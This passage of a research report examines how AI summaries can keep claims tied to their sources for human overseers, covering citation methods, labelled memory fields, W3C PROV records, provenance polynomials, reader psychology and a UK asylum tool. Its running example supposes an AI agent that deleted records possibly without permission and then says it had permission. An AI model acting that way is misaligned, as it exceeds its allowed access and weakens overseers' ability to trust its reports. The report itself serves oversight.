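A model can add citations as it writes, or a second step can attach them to a finished draft. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) calls the first approach G-Cite and the second P-Cite, and compares them on four datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B for nearly all methods. The paper defines correctness as a combination of citation precision and recall against a reference list, and coverage as the share of the reference citations that appear in the answer.

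| Dataset | G-Cite correctness | P-Cite correctness | G-Cite coverage | P-Cite coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALCE (general questions) | 21% | 42% | 37% | 75% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 12% | 12% | 65% | 78% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 27% | 26% | 97% | 99% |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 94% | 75% | 27% | 74% |

Adding citations after writing gave higher coverage on all four datasets, while adding them during writing was clearly more correct only on FEVER. Whether the system could search for documents mattered more than when it added citations. On FEVER, adding retrieval raised correctness from 27% to 77% when the system cited during writing.

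Saxena and colleagues recommend P-Cite as the default for high-stakes uses, but the FEVER row is a reason for caution. Their definitions of recall and coverage are almost the same, and don't explain why coverage is only 27% when a correctness of 94% requires a recall of at least 89%.

The recommendation also has a drawback for overseers. Wallat and colleagues point out that citations added afterwards are unfaithful by design, since the second step has no record of how the model reached its answer. A step that searches only for support also won't search for the agent's denial. When a model cites as it writes, its citations can at least reflect what it used, although Command R+ worked this way and still cited Nixon's speech.

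### What the reader still needs to know

A working citation mainly lets the reader find the original and check it. How much this helps depends on the length of the source. ALCE uses 100-word passages partly because people can check them easily, whereas a reader given a link to a 50-page transcript still has to search for the relevant passage.

A reader can't learn from the link how reliable the source is, whether it was in a position to know, or whether another cited source is a copy of it, so the summary has to state these things. The fifty-word summary of the deletion file does this once, where it notes that the ticket repeats the engineer's message. It also notes that the file contains no statement from the colleague. That sentence would get a recall of 0 under ALCE because the file has no passage about the missing statement to cite.

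## Ways to keep sources attached to claims

Checking a finished summary for lost sources is slow, and both people and programs miss many of them. It may be better to change how the system produces the summary. Developers can make a model select passages before it writes, put each claim's status in a labelled field, or keep a separate record of which claims rest on which sources.

### Selecting passages before writing

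A language model usually reads the whole file and writes freely, so the system has no record of which passages a sentence came from. If the model has to choose its passages first and then write from them, the system has a record of which passages to cite.

B and colleagues tested a simple version of this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model. A program called occams copied the most important sentences out of the documents. The model, instructed not to deviate from the facts or add any, then rewrote this extract as a readable paragraph. For comparison, the same model also summarised the documents freely. The documents were newswire stories, reports on cyber threats, and a mixture of tweets, Reddit posts and news items about disasters.

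Another program then found the three sentences closest in meaning to each summary sentence, and three annotators judged whether those sentences supported or contradicted it. They judged 30 summary sentences for each method in each collection. This is how often they found a contradiction:

| Collection | Annotators | Rewritten extract | Free summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newswire | Analysts | 5.6% | 13.3% |
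| Cyber threats | Analysts | 7.8% | 14.4% |
| Cyber threats | Security experts | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| Disasters | Analysts | 8.9% | 8.9% |

The rewritten extracts were also fully supported more often in all three collections, at rates of at least 74% for newswire and cyber threats and 59% for disasters. They covered about as much of the content of human-written summaries as the free summaries did.

The comparison favoured the extracts. An extract typically had about five sentences, so annotators who saw three of them saw more than half of it. But readers of a rewritten extract would have the same advantage, because they would have much less text to search. The annotators also disagreed a lot. One marked 16 contradictions in the cyber threat summaries, another marked three and the third marked none. Some of the contradictions weren't errors in the summary, because the search had returned a sentence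 about a different date.

Rewriting still changed how certain some claims sounded. In one cyber threat report, a network compromise was "likely" in the original but "highly likely" in the rewritten extract, despite the instruction not to deviate. Selecting passages limits what the model can bring in from elsewhere in the file, but the model can still change the wording of those passages.

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, let the model do the selecting and added a planning step:

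1. The model copies out relevant passages word for word. A program looks for each one in the documents and discards any that it can't find.
2. The model sorts the passages into groups, one for each sentence of the summary.
3. The model writes one sentence at a time from its group of passages and the sentences it has already written.

Each sentence then cites the passages in its group. The researchers compared this with the ALCE method, in which a model cites whole documents as it writes. Both methods used Google's Gemini. In the version that people checked, the model did the planning and writing together.

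| Task | Method | Fully supported sentences | Time to check | Cited text per sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News summaries | Select first | 80% | 22 seconds | 75 tokens |
| News summaries | Cite documents | 89% | 47 seconds | 844 tokens |
| Long answers | Select first | 94% | 35 seconds | 48 tokens |
| Long answers | Cite documents | 88% | 59 seconds | 2,153 tokens |

Checking took roughly half as long, but in the news summaries fewer sentences had full support. The model writes each sentence from documents in which the selected passages are highlighted, so it can include details from the surrounding text. Slobodkin and colleagues found that the missing support was often in the same sentence as the selected passage or in an adjacent sentence.

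The words that identify a claim's source are often in the surrounding text, so a method that looks for the shortest passage supporting a sentence can miss them. If an engineer wrote "I asked a colleague about this. There was no permission", the second sentence would be enough to support "the agent had no permission", and a link to it would leave out the colleague. A system for overseers should therefore select the words that identify the speaker along with the claim, even when a shorter passage would support the sentence.

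The model may also leave out something important. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 models on summarising 100 American civil rights cases, some as long as half a million tokens. It compared their summaries with experts' using a checklist of 26 items, such as the filing date, the parties and any settlement. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 67% but a recall of only 55%, so it left out more than it got wrong. Newer models may do better. Going through the documents in pieces and filling in the checklist along the way raised recall by an average of 28 points over the top models' summaries.

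The GAVEL agent fills in the same checklist by searching the case documents, and it stores each value with the exact supporting words, the document and the location. In the deletion file, a checklist item such as "Does anyone dispute this?" could have stopped the model from leaving out the agent's denial. But no checklist covers everything, and Dou and colleagues found that 78% of the experts' summaries contained facts that fit none of the 26 items.

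### Recording each step of the writing

A list of selected passages shows what went into a sentence but not what the model did with it. Wan, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *GenerationPrograms*, had GPT-4o write a short computer program for every sentence of its answer. The program names the source sentences and what to do with them. It can paraphrase a sentence, compress it, fuse several into one, or copy one unchanged. Separate calls to the model then carry out these operations. A program for the deletion file might look like this:

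`compress(fuse(message_1, agent_statement_1))`

The citations are the source sentences listed in the program. The system can also save the text after each operation, so a checker can see whether "a colleague told me" disappeared during fusion or compression. A summariser that writes everything in one step leaves no intermediate texts to compare.

The researchers compared this method with asking GPT-4o to cite individual sentences as it wrote. The scores below combine citation precision and recall.

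| Task | Cite while writing | GenerationPrograms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual questions | 54% | 79% |
| Long answers | 54% | 83% |
| News summaries | 55% | 90% |

Every sentence written with GenerationPrograms had a citation, while the usual method left 16% to 36% of sentences without one. The answers got slightly worse. On the long answers, the overlap with reference answers fell from 40% to 32%, although human judges saw a smaller decline.

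The program also reduces the computation needed for repairs. An automatic checker tests whether each operation's output follows from its input. If it doesn't, the system generates five new versions and keeps the first one that passes. On the long answers, only 4.5% of operations needed this, and repairs raised the share that passed to 97.2%. On the factual questions, repairs raised the share from 85.8% to 87.7%, so about one in eight operations still failed.

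The fusion operation would be risky in an evidence file. Wan and colleagues define it as merging sentences while "resolving redundancy and reconciling differing viewpoints". That suits an encyclopaedia-style answer, but here the redundancy between the engineer's message and the ticket is a sign of copying, and the difference between the engineer's view and the agent's is what the overseer has to judge. A fused sentence could cite both sources and still read "It is unclear whether the agent had permission", which hides who said what. The published version has no operation that places two claims side by side and names both speakers, but developers could add one because the system accepts new operations.

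Wan and colleagues also say that the method isn't designed for complex reasoning. For example, if nobody can find a record of permission, concluding that the agent had none is an inference, which paraphrasing and fusing can't produce. A summary that contains such an inference needs to label it.

### Putting standing in labelled fields

Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested whether the standing of a claim survives compression better in a labelled field than in an aside. Before an AI agent's note goes into its memory, the agent writes it in this form:

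- CLAIM: what the source asserts
- SOURCE: who or what it came from
- CERTAINTY: asserted, hedged, rumour or unverified
- AS_OF: when the claim held

Kwon compares the fields to evidentials. An empty field is as noticeable as a missing verb ending.

The main experiment used 60 invented claims about office projects, medicine, news, personal memories, schedules, estimates and conflicting reports. Kwon wrote each claim in two ways, with the same source and degree of certainty. One version put the source and certainty in brackets after the claim, and the other put them on separate lines with labels. One claim, for example, was that a patient is allergic to penicillin. Its source was the patient's adult son, and nobody had checked the records.

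A model received each version in a batch of eight notes and had to compress the batch to at most 25 words, or 12 in a harder test. The other notes were the same for both versions. The model then read only the compressed text and judged whether it stated the claim as fact, qualified it, or left it out. Kwon ran every test three times, giving 360 results per version for each model.

| Test | Standing kept with labels | Standing kept in brackets | Claims where labels did better | Claims where brackets did better |
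| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.3% | 14.4% | 37 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.1% | 40.8% | 30 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, new claims | 28.6% | 13.1% | 38 | 1 |

The last row shows a replication. Kwon wrote 60 new claims and, before running the test, published a prediction and a rule for deciding whether it had failed. The gain was again close to 16 percentage points.

Labels are far from a complete solution, since Haiku still lost the standing of most labelled claims. But with the 25-word limit, it stored only 11% of the labelled claims as plain facts, compared with 28% of the bracketed ones. It dropped about half of the claims entirely in both versions. An overseer is probably better off not seeing a rumour than seeing it stated as fact, unless the rumour is the only sign of a serious problem.

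The effect was small in earlier tests with looser limits, when the model didn't have to cut much. Labels are therefore most useful for one-line notes, headlines and memories that an agent compresses repeatedly.

### What makes the labels work

The labelled notes were slightly longer than the bracketed ones, so the models might have kept more from them because of their length. To test this, Kwon added an irrelevant sentence, "Filed with the rest", to the bracketed version, making it the longest of the six formats. This made almost no difference on Haiku (0.8 points). On Sonnet the longer version did 10 points worse, but a scoring program that doesn't use a language model scored it higher. Kwon concludes only that extra length doesn't help.

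Adding labels to information that was already on separate lines raised retention by 9.7 points on Haiku and 12.8 on Sonnet. This can't be confirmed with the scoring program, because it doesn't count a phrase like "CERTAINTY: rumor" as a hedge. Taking the information out of brackets also helped, though the gain on Haiku could have been due to chance. Writing it in full sentences, such as "This came from the patient's son", raised retention by a further 12.5 points on Haiku but made no difference on Sonnet.

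Overall, Kwon couldn't detect a difference between labelled fields and full sentences, although the results are too uncertain to show that they work equally well. A sentence that reads normally, such as "The source is a colleague whom the engineer doesn't name", may keep the source attached to a claim about as well as labelled fields do.

Another advantage of the labels is that a simple program can check them. Kwon's program compares the record with the original text and applies three rules. If the original contains a hedge, CERTAINTY can't be "asserted". If the original names a speaker, SOURCE can't be empty, and if it gives a date, AS_OF can't be empty. The program still needs word lists for the original text, but no longer for the rewritten version.

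Adding a claim's lost standing back as an aside did not help in a small pilot. Kwon had a model repair ten notes that had lost this information, and the model changed eight. The next compression removed the repairs, and none of the final memories improved.

### Where labelled fields fail

Labels helped least on the seven claims whose sources disagreed, where the gain was about 12 points on Haiku and close to zero on Sonnet. In one of them, the sales team says that the Helsinki office owns a client relationship, but the account plan lists Berlin. There is only one SOURCE field, so both sources have to fit into it as a compressed clause, the kind of text that models tend to cut.

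The deletion file has the same problem, because the engineer and the agent disagree about permission. Kwon suggests a format with room for several sources but hasn't tested one. Separate records for each side might also work, but a model could then keep one and drop the other.

A field can also contain the wrong value. If a model fills in "asserted" for a rumour, the record looks more carefully checked than an ordinary sentence would. Kwon's program detects the error only if the original contains a hedge it recognises. Overseers should remember that a model may have filled in the form.

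The evidence comes from one researcher, Kwon, who wrote all the notes, in English, for two models from the same company, which also made the judging models. Kwon labelled 50 of the memories by hand without knowing which version they came from, and agreed with the model's judgement on 86% of them. That sample is too small to rule out a scoring bias as large as the effect. An earlier version of the experiment with only ten claims found a gain of 3.7 points, which could have been chance, so the result depends on which claims the test includes.

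Kwon supplied the field values in the main experiment, but in practice a model would have to work them out. In a pilot with ten notes, a model filled in all four fields every time, and the number of memories that kept their standing rose from three to seven. This result is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

### Recording derivation with W3C PROV

Each label describes one claim, so a reader can tell that two claims come from the same place only by comparing their source fields and recognising the connection. A separate record can store these connections in a form that a program can follow.

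W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) provides a standard vocabulary for such records. Its four most important terms are:

- **Entity:** a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a document, a file or an idea.
- **Activity:** something that happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities, such as copying a message or writing a summary.
- **Agent:** a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for an entity or an activity. In the deletion file, this includes the engineer as well as the AI agent.
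- **Derivation:** turning one entity into another, or making a new entity from an existing one.

Part of the record for the deletion file could look like this:

| PROV statement | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| `wasAttributedTo(remark, colleague)` | The colleague made the remark |
| `wasDerivedFrom(message, remark)` | The engineer's message passes on the remark |
| `wasDerivedFrom(ticket, message, [prov:type='prov:Quotation'])` | The ticket copies the message |
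| `used(summarising, ticket)` | The summariser received the ticket |
| `wasDerivedFrom(summary, message)` | The summary relies on the message |

A program that follows the derivations back from the ticket will reach the message and then the remark. Because the ticket and the message both trace back to the remark, the program can warn the overseer that they aren't independent sources. Historians do the same with family trees of manuscripts. The remark can have its own entry even though nobody wrote it down, because an entity doesn't have to be a document.

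The record is only as reliable as the derivations in it. Software can easily log that the summariser received the ticket, but this doesn't show that the summary relied on it. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint, but the painting isn't derived from it. The standard doesn't specify how to establish a derivation, so it doesn't ensure that citations are faithful.

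PROV also defines a primary source as something produced by an agent with direct experience of the topic. W3C treats this as a relation between two entities, not a permanent quality of a document. The engineer's message could be a primary source for a report on what people in the office were saying, but not for one on whether the agent had permission.

The record itself needs a source. PROV lets people group statements into a named "bundle" and record who made it and when, which is especially useful if an AI agent logs its own actions. Without this information, an overseer can't tell whether a person checked the derivations or a model guessed them.

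### Provenance polynomials

The PROV statements above show which sources lie behind a claim, but not whether the claim needs all of them or whether any one would be enough. In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) express this distinction for database results by giving every record its own letter. They multiply the letters when a result needs both records and add them when either would be enough. The resulting expression, called a provenance polynomial, follows the usual rules of school algebra, except that there is no subtraction.

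Suppose the overseer of the deletion file also finds a complete register of permissions, with no entry for this deletion. The claim is that the agent deleted the records without permission. Let *a* be the system log, *b* the engineer's message and *c* the register. The log shows who deleted the records, and either the message or the register can support the lack of permission. The polynomial is therefore:

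*ab* + *ac*

To see what happens if someone withdraws a source, the overseer sets its letter to zero. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) describes this method for deleted database records. If the engineer takes back her message, *b* is 0 and *ac* remains, so the claim still has support from the log and the register. If the log turns out to be forged, *a* is 0 and so is the whole expression. The claim then has no support, because neither the message nor the register shows who deleted the records.

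The claim has two lines of support, but they aren't independent because both depend on the log. This is easier to see when the polynomial is written as *a*(*b* + *c*).

Suppose each of the three sources has a 0.9 chance of being sound, independently of the others. A single line of support, such as *ab*, then holds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Because the two lines share the log, the chance that at least one holds is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1²) = 0.89. If they shared no sources, it would be 1 − 0.19² = 0.96, so sharing the log reduces what the second line adds from 15 percentage points to 8.

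An ordinary list of references loses this structure. *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (2023) includes an example with the same structure, in which most notations give *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₃, while one that records only the set of sources gives *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. An overseer who had only the shorter version and had lost the engineer's message might conclude that the claim had no support left. In an example from Green and colleagues, two database results have the same pair of sources, but the first result can be calculated from the first source alone and the second result from the second source alone. If the first source is untrustworthy, only the second result still has support that doesn't depend on it.

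The notation can also handle copies. Let *R* be the colleague's remark, *M* the engineer's message and *T* the ticket. The message supports the lack of permission through *RM*, and the ticket supports it through *RMT*, since it depends on the other two. Together they give *RM* + *RMT*. *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance* (Tannen, 2017) lists a rule called absorption, under which *x* + *xy* = *x*. This reduces the expression to *RM*, removing the ticket. This is right because the ticket can't be sound unless the message and the remark are.

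### One record for several purposes

A system can store a polynomial once and use it to answer different questions. Tannen shows how to calculate a confidence score by multiplying the scores of the sources in each line of support and taking the highest product. If the log scores 0.9, the message 0.6 and the register 0.8, then the log and message together score 0.54, the log and register together score 0.72, and the claim gets 0.72. This rule is cautious, because a second line of support adds nothing to the score, even when it is independent.

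Secrecy levels work in a similar way. Each line is as secret as its most secret source, and the claim is as secret as its least secret line. If the log is public, the register confidential and the message top secret, a reader with confidential clearance can see the claim and its support from the log and the register, but not the message.

This technique works in practice. Green and his colleagues developed the framework for a database system called Orchestra, where Tannen puts the overhead at about 30%. *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) shows how to get the polynomials from ordinary databases by rewriting the queries.

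Provenance is harder to record for a language model's summary than for a database query. A query specifies exactly how to combine the records, so the system can calculate the provenance polynomial automatically. A summary comes with no such specification, so somebody has to decide which sources a claim needs together and which are alternatives. The programs in GenerationPrograms record which sentences went into each operation, but not whether one of those sentences would have been enough on its own. Tannen compares recording only joint use to keeping a log, and argues that deciding what to trust also requires knowing the alternatives.

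The polynomials also handle evidence against a claim poorly. The agent's statement that it had permission can't be included in *RM* because it doesn't support the claim. Tannen said in 2017 that it was still unclear how to track negative information. An overseer can partly get around this by keeping a second polynomial for the opposite claim. A failed search can also count as a source if someone records who searched the register, when, and what they looked for.

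### The deletion file with all three methods

To repair the nine-word summary, the system first selects the log entry, the engineer's sentence including "a colleague told me", and the agent's statement. It then writes a labelled record for each claim, with separate records for the two sides of the dispute. Finally, it adds the derivations. The result could look like this:

> The system log shows, in a timestamped entry, that the agent deleted the records. The evidence conflicts on whether it had permission. In a dated message, an engineer writes that a colleague told her the agent had no permission. The colleague's remark is undated, and it is unclear how the colleague knew. The agent says in a dated statement that it had permission, which it would know but has an interest in saying. The ticket copies the engineer's message and adds no support. The file contains no statement from the colleague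 and no record of a permission.

A real summary would give the actual dates and link each letter to its document. The remark has no document, which is a reason to call the colleague. If the colleague denies making it, *R* is 0 and nothing in the file supports the claim that the agent had no permission. The only evidence on the question would then be the agent's statement, which still comes from an interested party.

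None of these studies tested the three methods together. They measured whether citations support sentences and whether standing is preserved, but not whether anyone makes better decisions as a result.

### What it costs

The repaired summary has about 130 words, compared with nine in the original and about fifty in the version that only adds the sources in prose. That length is acceptable for a file with four items but not for one with four hundred. A sensible compromise is to use the full format only for claims that could change the decision, and to put the plain-language sentences first for readers who won't study the table. Somebody still has to decide which claims could change the decision, and a mistake in that choice will be hard to see in the summary.

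The methods also need more computing, because selecting, planning and writing take several calls to a model instead of one. If the first step misses a passage, the later steps can't use it. The extra computing usually costs little compared with human work. Experts take between one and four hours to write one of the legal summaries that Dou and colleagues used, and more time to update it as the case develops. A model can fill in most of the fields, but a person should check the ones that matter. Some information, such as how the colleague knew about the permission, isn't in the file, so somebody has to ask.

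Disclosure is the most difficult problem, because a source may have spoken in confidence, and a reader who knows the name could retaliate. PROV records can refer to a restricted document by an identifier alone. An overseer could then see that two reports come from source *R* without learning who *R* is, which prevents double counting at little risk to the source.

But an identifier doesn't help the reader judge whether the colleague was in a position to know. The reader needs a source descriptor for that, and a good descriptor can reveal who the person is. "The manager who approves deletions" is very informative but probably fits only one person in the company. The reader would learn almost nothing from "a member of staff", though it would protect the colleague.

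The secrecy rule doesn't help here either, because only *R* supports the claim that the agent had no permission. If a reader isn't allowed to know about *R*, the summarizer has no other evidence to show, and should state that the claim is second-hand and that its source is being withheld. Otherwise the reader gets the same bare assertion as in the nine-word version.

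## How people use source information

The repaired summary of the deletion file is an improvement only if it helps overseers make better judgments. Psychologists have studied how people react to source cues since at least the 1930s. Experiments on text written by language models are newer, and they mostly measure trust, apparent usefulness or checking time, which are easier to measure than decision quality.

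### Readers discount a weak source, then stop

For *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss gave Yale students short articles on four topical questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a nuclear-powered submarine. Each article had the same text but named either a source that most students trusted or one that most distrusted. They attributed the submarine article either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of students considered trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% considered trustworthy.

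The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. The table shows the share who moved towards the article's conclusion, minus the share who moved away from it. It covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions.

| Time of the opinion | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediately after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
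| Four weeks later | 12.3% | 14.0% |

The source cue clearly influenced students' opinions at first, but the effect was gone a month later. Students answered about 3.3 of four factual questions correctly whichever source they had, so the cue didn't affect how much they learned. The more trusted source also wasn't more persuasive on every topic. On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist whom few students trusted changed slightly more minds than *Fortune* magazine did.

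Earlier research on army films had found a similar delayed effect, known as the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggest that readers stop connecting a claim with its source unless something prompts them. After four weeks, between 55% and 77% of the students in each group could still name the source when asked. The more obvious explanation, that people forget the source before the message, may still account for part of the effect, since recall was worst among students who had originally disagreed with a distrusted source, and those are the people in whom a sleeper effect can occur.

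Researchers argued for decades about whether the effect was real. Critics in the 1970s pointed out that nobody had found a statistically significant rise in agreement with a distrusted source. Researchers had found a significant difference between that small rise and the fall in agreement with trusted sources, but the fall could be ordinary forgetting of a persuasive message. Later experiments did produce a reliable rise, mainly when the message was convincing in itself and readers learned after reading it that the source was weak.

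Hovland and Weiss printed the source's name at the end of each article, which is also where most summaries put their citations. If the later results apply to summaries, readers should remember "An engineer who heard it from a colleague says there was no permission" better than the same claim followed by a note on its source.

Reminding people of the source also helps. In 1953 Herbert Kelman and Hovland played school students a recorded radio talk on juvenile delinquency. Before asking for the students' opinions again later, they reminded some of them who the speaker was, and among them the difference between trusted and distrusted speakers returned. An overseer who reads a summary on Monday and approves a shutdown on Friday should therefore see the source descriptor again on the approval form. These experiments measured opinions on public issues, so the effect could be quite different in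 size when people judge an evidence file.

### Quotation and paraphrase

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) measured what readers gain and lose as a system moves from copying its sources to rewriting them. It distinguishes five levels of rewriting. The examples here apply its definitions to the engineer's message.

| Level | What the system may do | Example |
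| --- | --- | --- |
| Extract | List passages from the sources | The paragraph containing the engineer's remark |
| Quotation | Join exact quotations with a few words of its own | The engineer writes: "A colleague told me there was no permission" |
| Paraphrase | Reword, but keep all the information | The engineer heard from a colleague that there was no permission |
| Condensed answer | Drop details and draw conclusions that follow from the sources | According to the engineer, there was no permission |
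| Free answer | Add claims that have no citation | The agent ignored company policy |

The colleague disappears at the fourth level, even though the system has followed the rules.

Thirty-one crowd workers judged answers to 480 questions, including ordinary web searches, medical questions and questions that required combining facts from several sources. They rated how useful each answer seemed. The researchers also timed them as they checked whether the cited passages supported each sentence.

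Rewording quotations as paraphrases meant to contain the same information raised checking time by more than 40%. Some of the most freely worded answers took three times as long to check as quotations. Having more citations to read explains only part of the increase. Google's Gemini gave one citation per cited sentence, fewer than the quoted answers, but its sentences took longer to check than quotations.

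Support also became weaker. When GPT-4 answered freely and another program added the citations afterwards, the cited passages fully supported only 43% of GPT-4's sentences. For Gemini, the figure was 15%. These systems are now old, but the time people take to check citations depends partly on how they read, which has changed less.

Raters found the freer answers more useful than the extracts, by as much as 200%. That percentage is hard to interpret because the ratings ran from 1 to 3, so a 200% rise would require every extract to score 1 and every freer answer to score 3. It was probably calculated from rescaled ratings. The raters also often lacked the knowledge to tell whether an answer was correct.

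Still, the preference makes sense. One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer listed the nationalities of the films and the directors, and readers had to work out the answer themselves. The condensed answer began with "No". For the medical questions, paraphrases seemed no more useful than quotations, and answers became more useful only when the system could cut irrelevant details.

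A summary can give more source detail for some claims than for others. The overseer of the deletion file doesn't need a quotation to learn that the log records a deletion. But for the disputed claim about permission, the engineer's exact words are much quicker to check than a paraphrase and take up hardly more space.

### Citations that nobody opens

A citation can affect readers who never look at it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer was at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links to relevant pages, while others got links the researchers had picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

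People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Relevant citations raised trust more than random ones, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. The increase disappeared when people looked at the random links. Their trust ratings for those answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

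Participants could see a link's address by hovering over it, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. Even this figure overstates how much they checked the sources, because seeing an address is a much weaker check than reading the page.

Participants also trusted the relevant links more than they should have. ChatGPT wrote each answer first, and the researchers then entered the answer into Google and attached the top results, so the model had used none of the cited pages. Participants had no way of knowing this. A link that supports an answer is useful however it was found, but participants probably trusted the links partly because they believed the chatbot had read some sources.

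People who checked a citation gave lower trust ratings. Ding and colleagues treat checking as a sign of distrust, on the theory that people monitor what they don't trust. But seeing the link's address could also have caused the distrust, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations because participants chose when to look.

People check sources even less in data from ordinary web use. The Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, which included nearly 69,000 Google searches according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on one of its sources in 1% of visits. They clicked on ordinary results in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% without one, according to Pew figures quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*. Google may show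 summaries mostly for questions that a short answer can settle, which could explain part of that gap.

An official with a duty to read the evidence has more reason to check a source than someone looking up a film's release date, so overseers may open more than 1% of their links. An organisation can find out by having its software record which links people open before they approve something. If almost nobody opens them, the links provide little protection, and the important source cues have to be in the text.

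### More sources and opposing sources

Adding source cues to a text can make each one less effective. In two studies, researchers told intelligence analysts how reliable their sources were and checked whether the analysts changed their judgements. The analysts in the second study, who had more sources, were less likely to make a significant change. The researchers suggest that a large amount of material leads analysts to rely on mental shortcuts. But the second study also replaced a simple reliable-or-unreliable label with a five-point scale, so the finer grades may have caused the difference. Analysts also had trouble interpreting the two-part grades of the Admiralty Code, even when they had no reports to read.

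Debate experiments have tested a different way to limit what readers see. In 2024, researchers led by Akbir Khan had two language models read a story and argue for opposite answers to a question about it. The judges saw only the arguments, not the story, and a program marked every quotation that matched the story word for word. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

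The matching program guarantees only that the words are in the story. A debater can still quote selectively, and the judge depends on the opponent to supply the missing context. In a 2023 experiment at New York University, human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people who had read the story, and 74% of the time after questioning one person, who argued for a wrong answer in half the cases. Quotations from the story were available in both versions, so most of the ten-point difference probably came from having an opponent.

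An ordinary summary is like the version with one adviser. A model that concludes "without permission" can support this with a verified quotation from the engineer, and the overseer would not know the conclusion is disputed without seeing the agent's denial. The stories are a favourable test for debate, however, because the text contains the right answer to each question. The deletion file may not contain the answer, and two skilled debaters could then make the evidence look more complete than it is.

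### The case for hiding the source

Scientific journals often hide authors' names from reviewers, a practice called masked or double-blind review, so that reviewers judge the work instead of the author's reputation. A 2022 experiment led by the economist Jürgen Huber found that reputation can have a strong effect on reviews. The researchers invited more than 3,300 people to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known younger colleague. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's and some neither.

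Rejection was recommended by 23% of the reviewers who saw Smith's name, 48% of those who saw no name, and 65% of those who saw Inoua's. A better record can be a reason to trust an author's calculations, but it seems unlikely to justify a difference this large when the reviewer has the whole paper.

A strong objection to showing overseers every cue about a source is that some cues can bias their judgment. An overseer who learns that a claim came from a vice-president may defer to the title, and one who learns a witness's nationality may discount the testimony out of prejudice. Neither cue shows whether the person was in a position to know what happened.

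Masked review works because most of the evidence is in the paper, so the reviewer can examine the method, data and argument without knowing who produced them. The editor still knows who the authors are and can keep their close colleagues from reviewing the paper. Masking protects poorly against fraud, since reviewers normally trust that the authors collected the data.

Hiding a source makes sense when readers can test the claim themselves, but it is dangerous when they have to take someone's word for it. A statement such as "There was no permission" has no method or data to examine, so the speaker's identity is most of the evidence. The CIA's weapons analysts were rather like masked reviewers when they assessed Curveball, because they could judge only whether his account was plausible.

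Many files contain both arguments and testimony. An engineer's name adds little to her argument that a log's timestamps are inconsistent, because anyone with the log can check it, but it matters who she is when she reports a conversation. A summary could therefore leave names and ranks out of the arguments but describe the access, record and motive of each source of testimony. Sometimes role and rank can't be separated. For example, "the manager who approves deletions" indicates both excellent access and a senior position.

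Another option is to reveal source information in stages. Some forensic laboratories have examiners analyse a fingerprint or other trace before they learn about the suspect, so that expectations don't affect what they see. Overseers could likewise assess a claim before they learn who made it. But this puts the source after the message, which is the order that produced the sleeper effect. A reasonable compromise is to give the claim's standing and the source's access first, as in "second-hand, from someone who may not have known", and the name and job title later or on request. The reader knows the reason for doubt from the start, without seeing the cues most likely to cause deference or prejudice.

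### Asylum interviews after the pilot

The UK's tool for summarising asylum interviews is one of the few official systems with evidence from both before and after it went into general use. In the pilot, the 105 places in the test group produced data on 334 cases, and the 30 in the comparison group produced data on 95. The Home Office reported an average saving of 23 minutes, or 32% of the time spent reviewing a transcript, which implies that the comparison group took about 72 minutes. Decision-makers logged these times themselves.

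The user survey had 26 responses, so the 23% who were not fully confident in the summaries were about six people. While 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information.

The department also piloted a second tool, which answers questions about conditions in asylum seekers' home countries and does give references. Only 5% of its users lacked confidence in its accuracy. This is consistent with references increasing confidence, but the two tools did different tasks, and fewer users wanted to keep the one with references (54% against 65%). Users' confidence also doesn't show that a tool is accurate, as the chatbot experiment with random citations demonstrated.

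The pilot's finding that decision quality didn't change has a more serious limitation. Specialists had already removed the faulty 9% of summaries, so the pilot tested how officials decide with checked summaries. After the tool went into general use in April 2026, specialists checked only a small sample.

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, draws on ministers' letters, parliamentary answers and freedom of information requests. The group campaigns against the use of AI in immigration decisions, but its main figures come from the Home Office. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July, and 45 (22%) failed. They examined 56 summaries a second time, and 30 (15% of the original sample) failed again.

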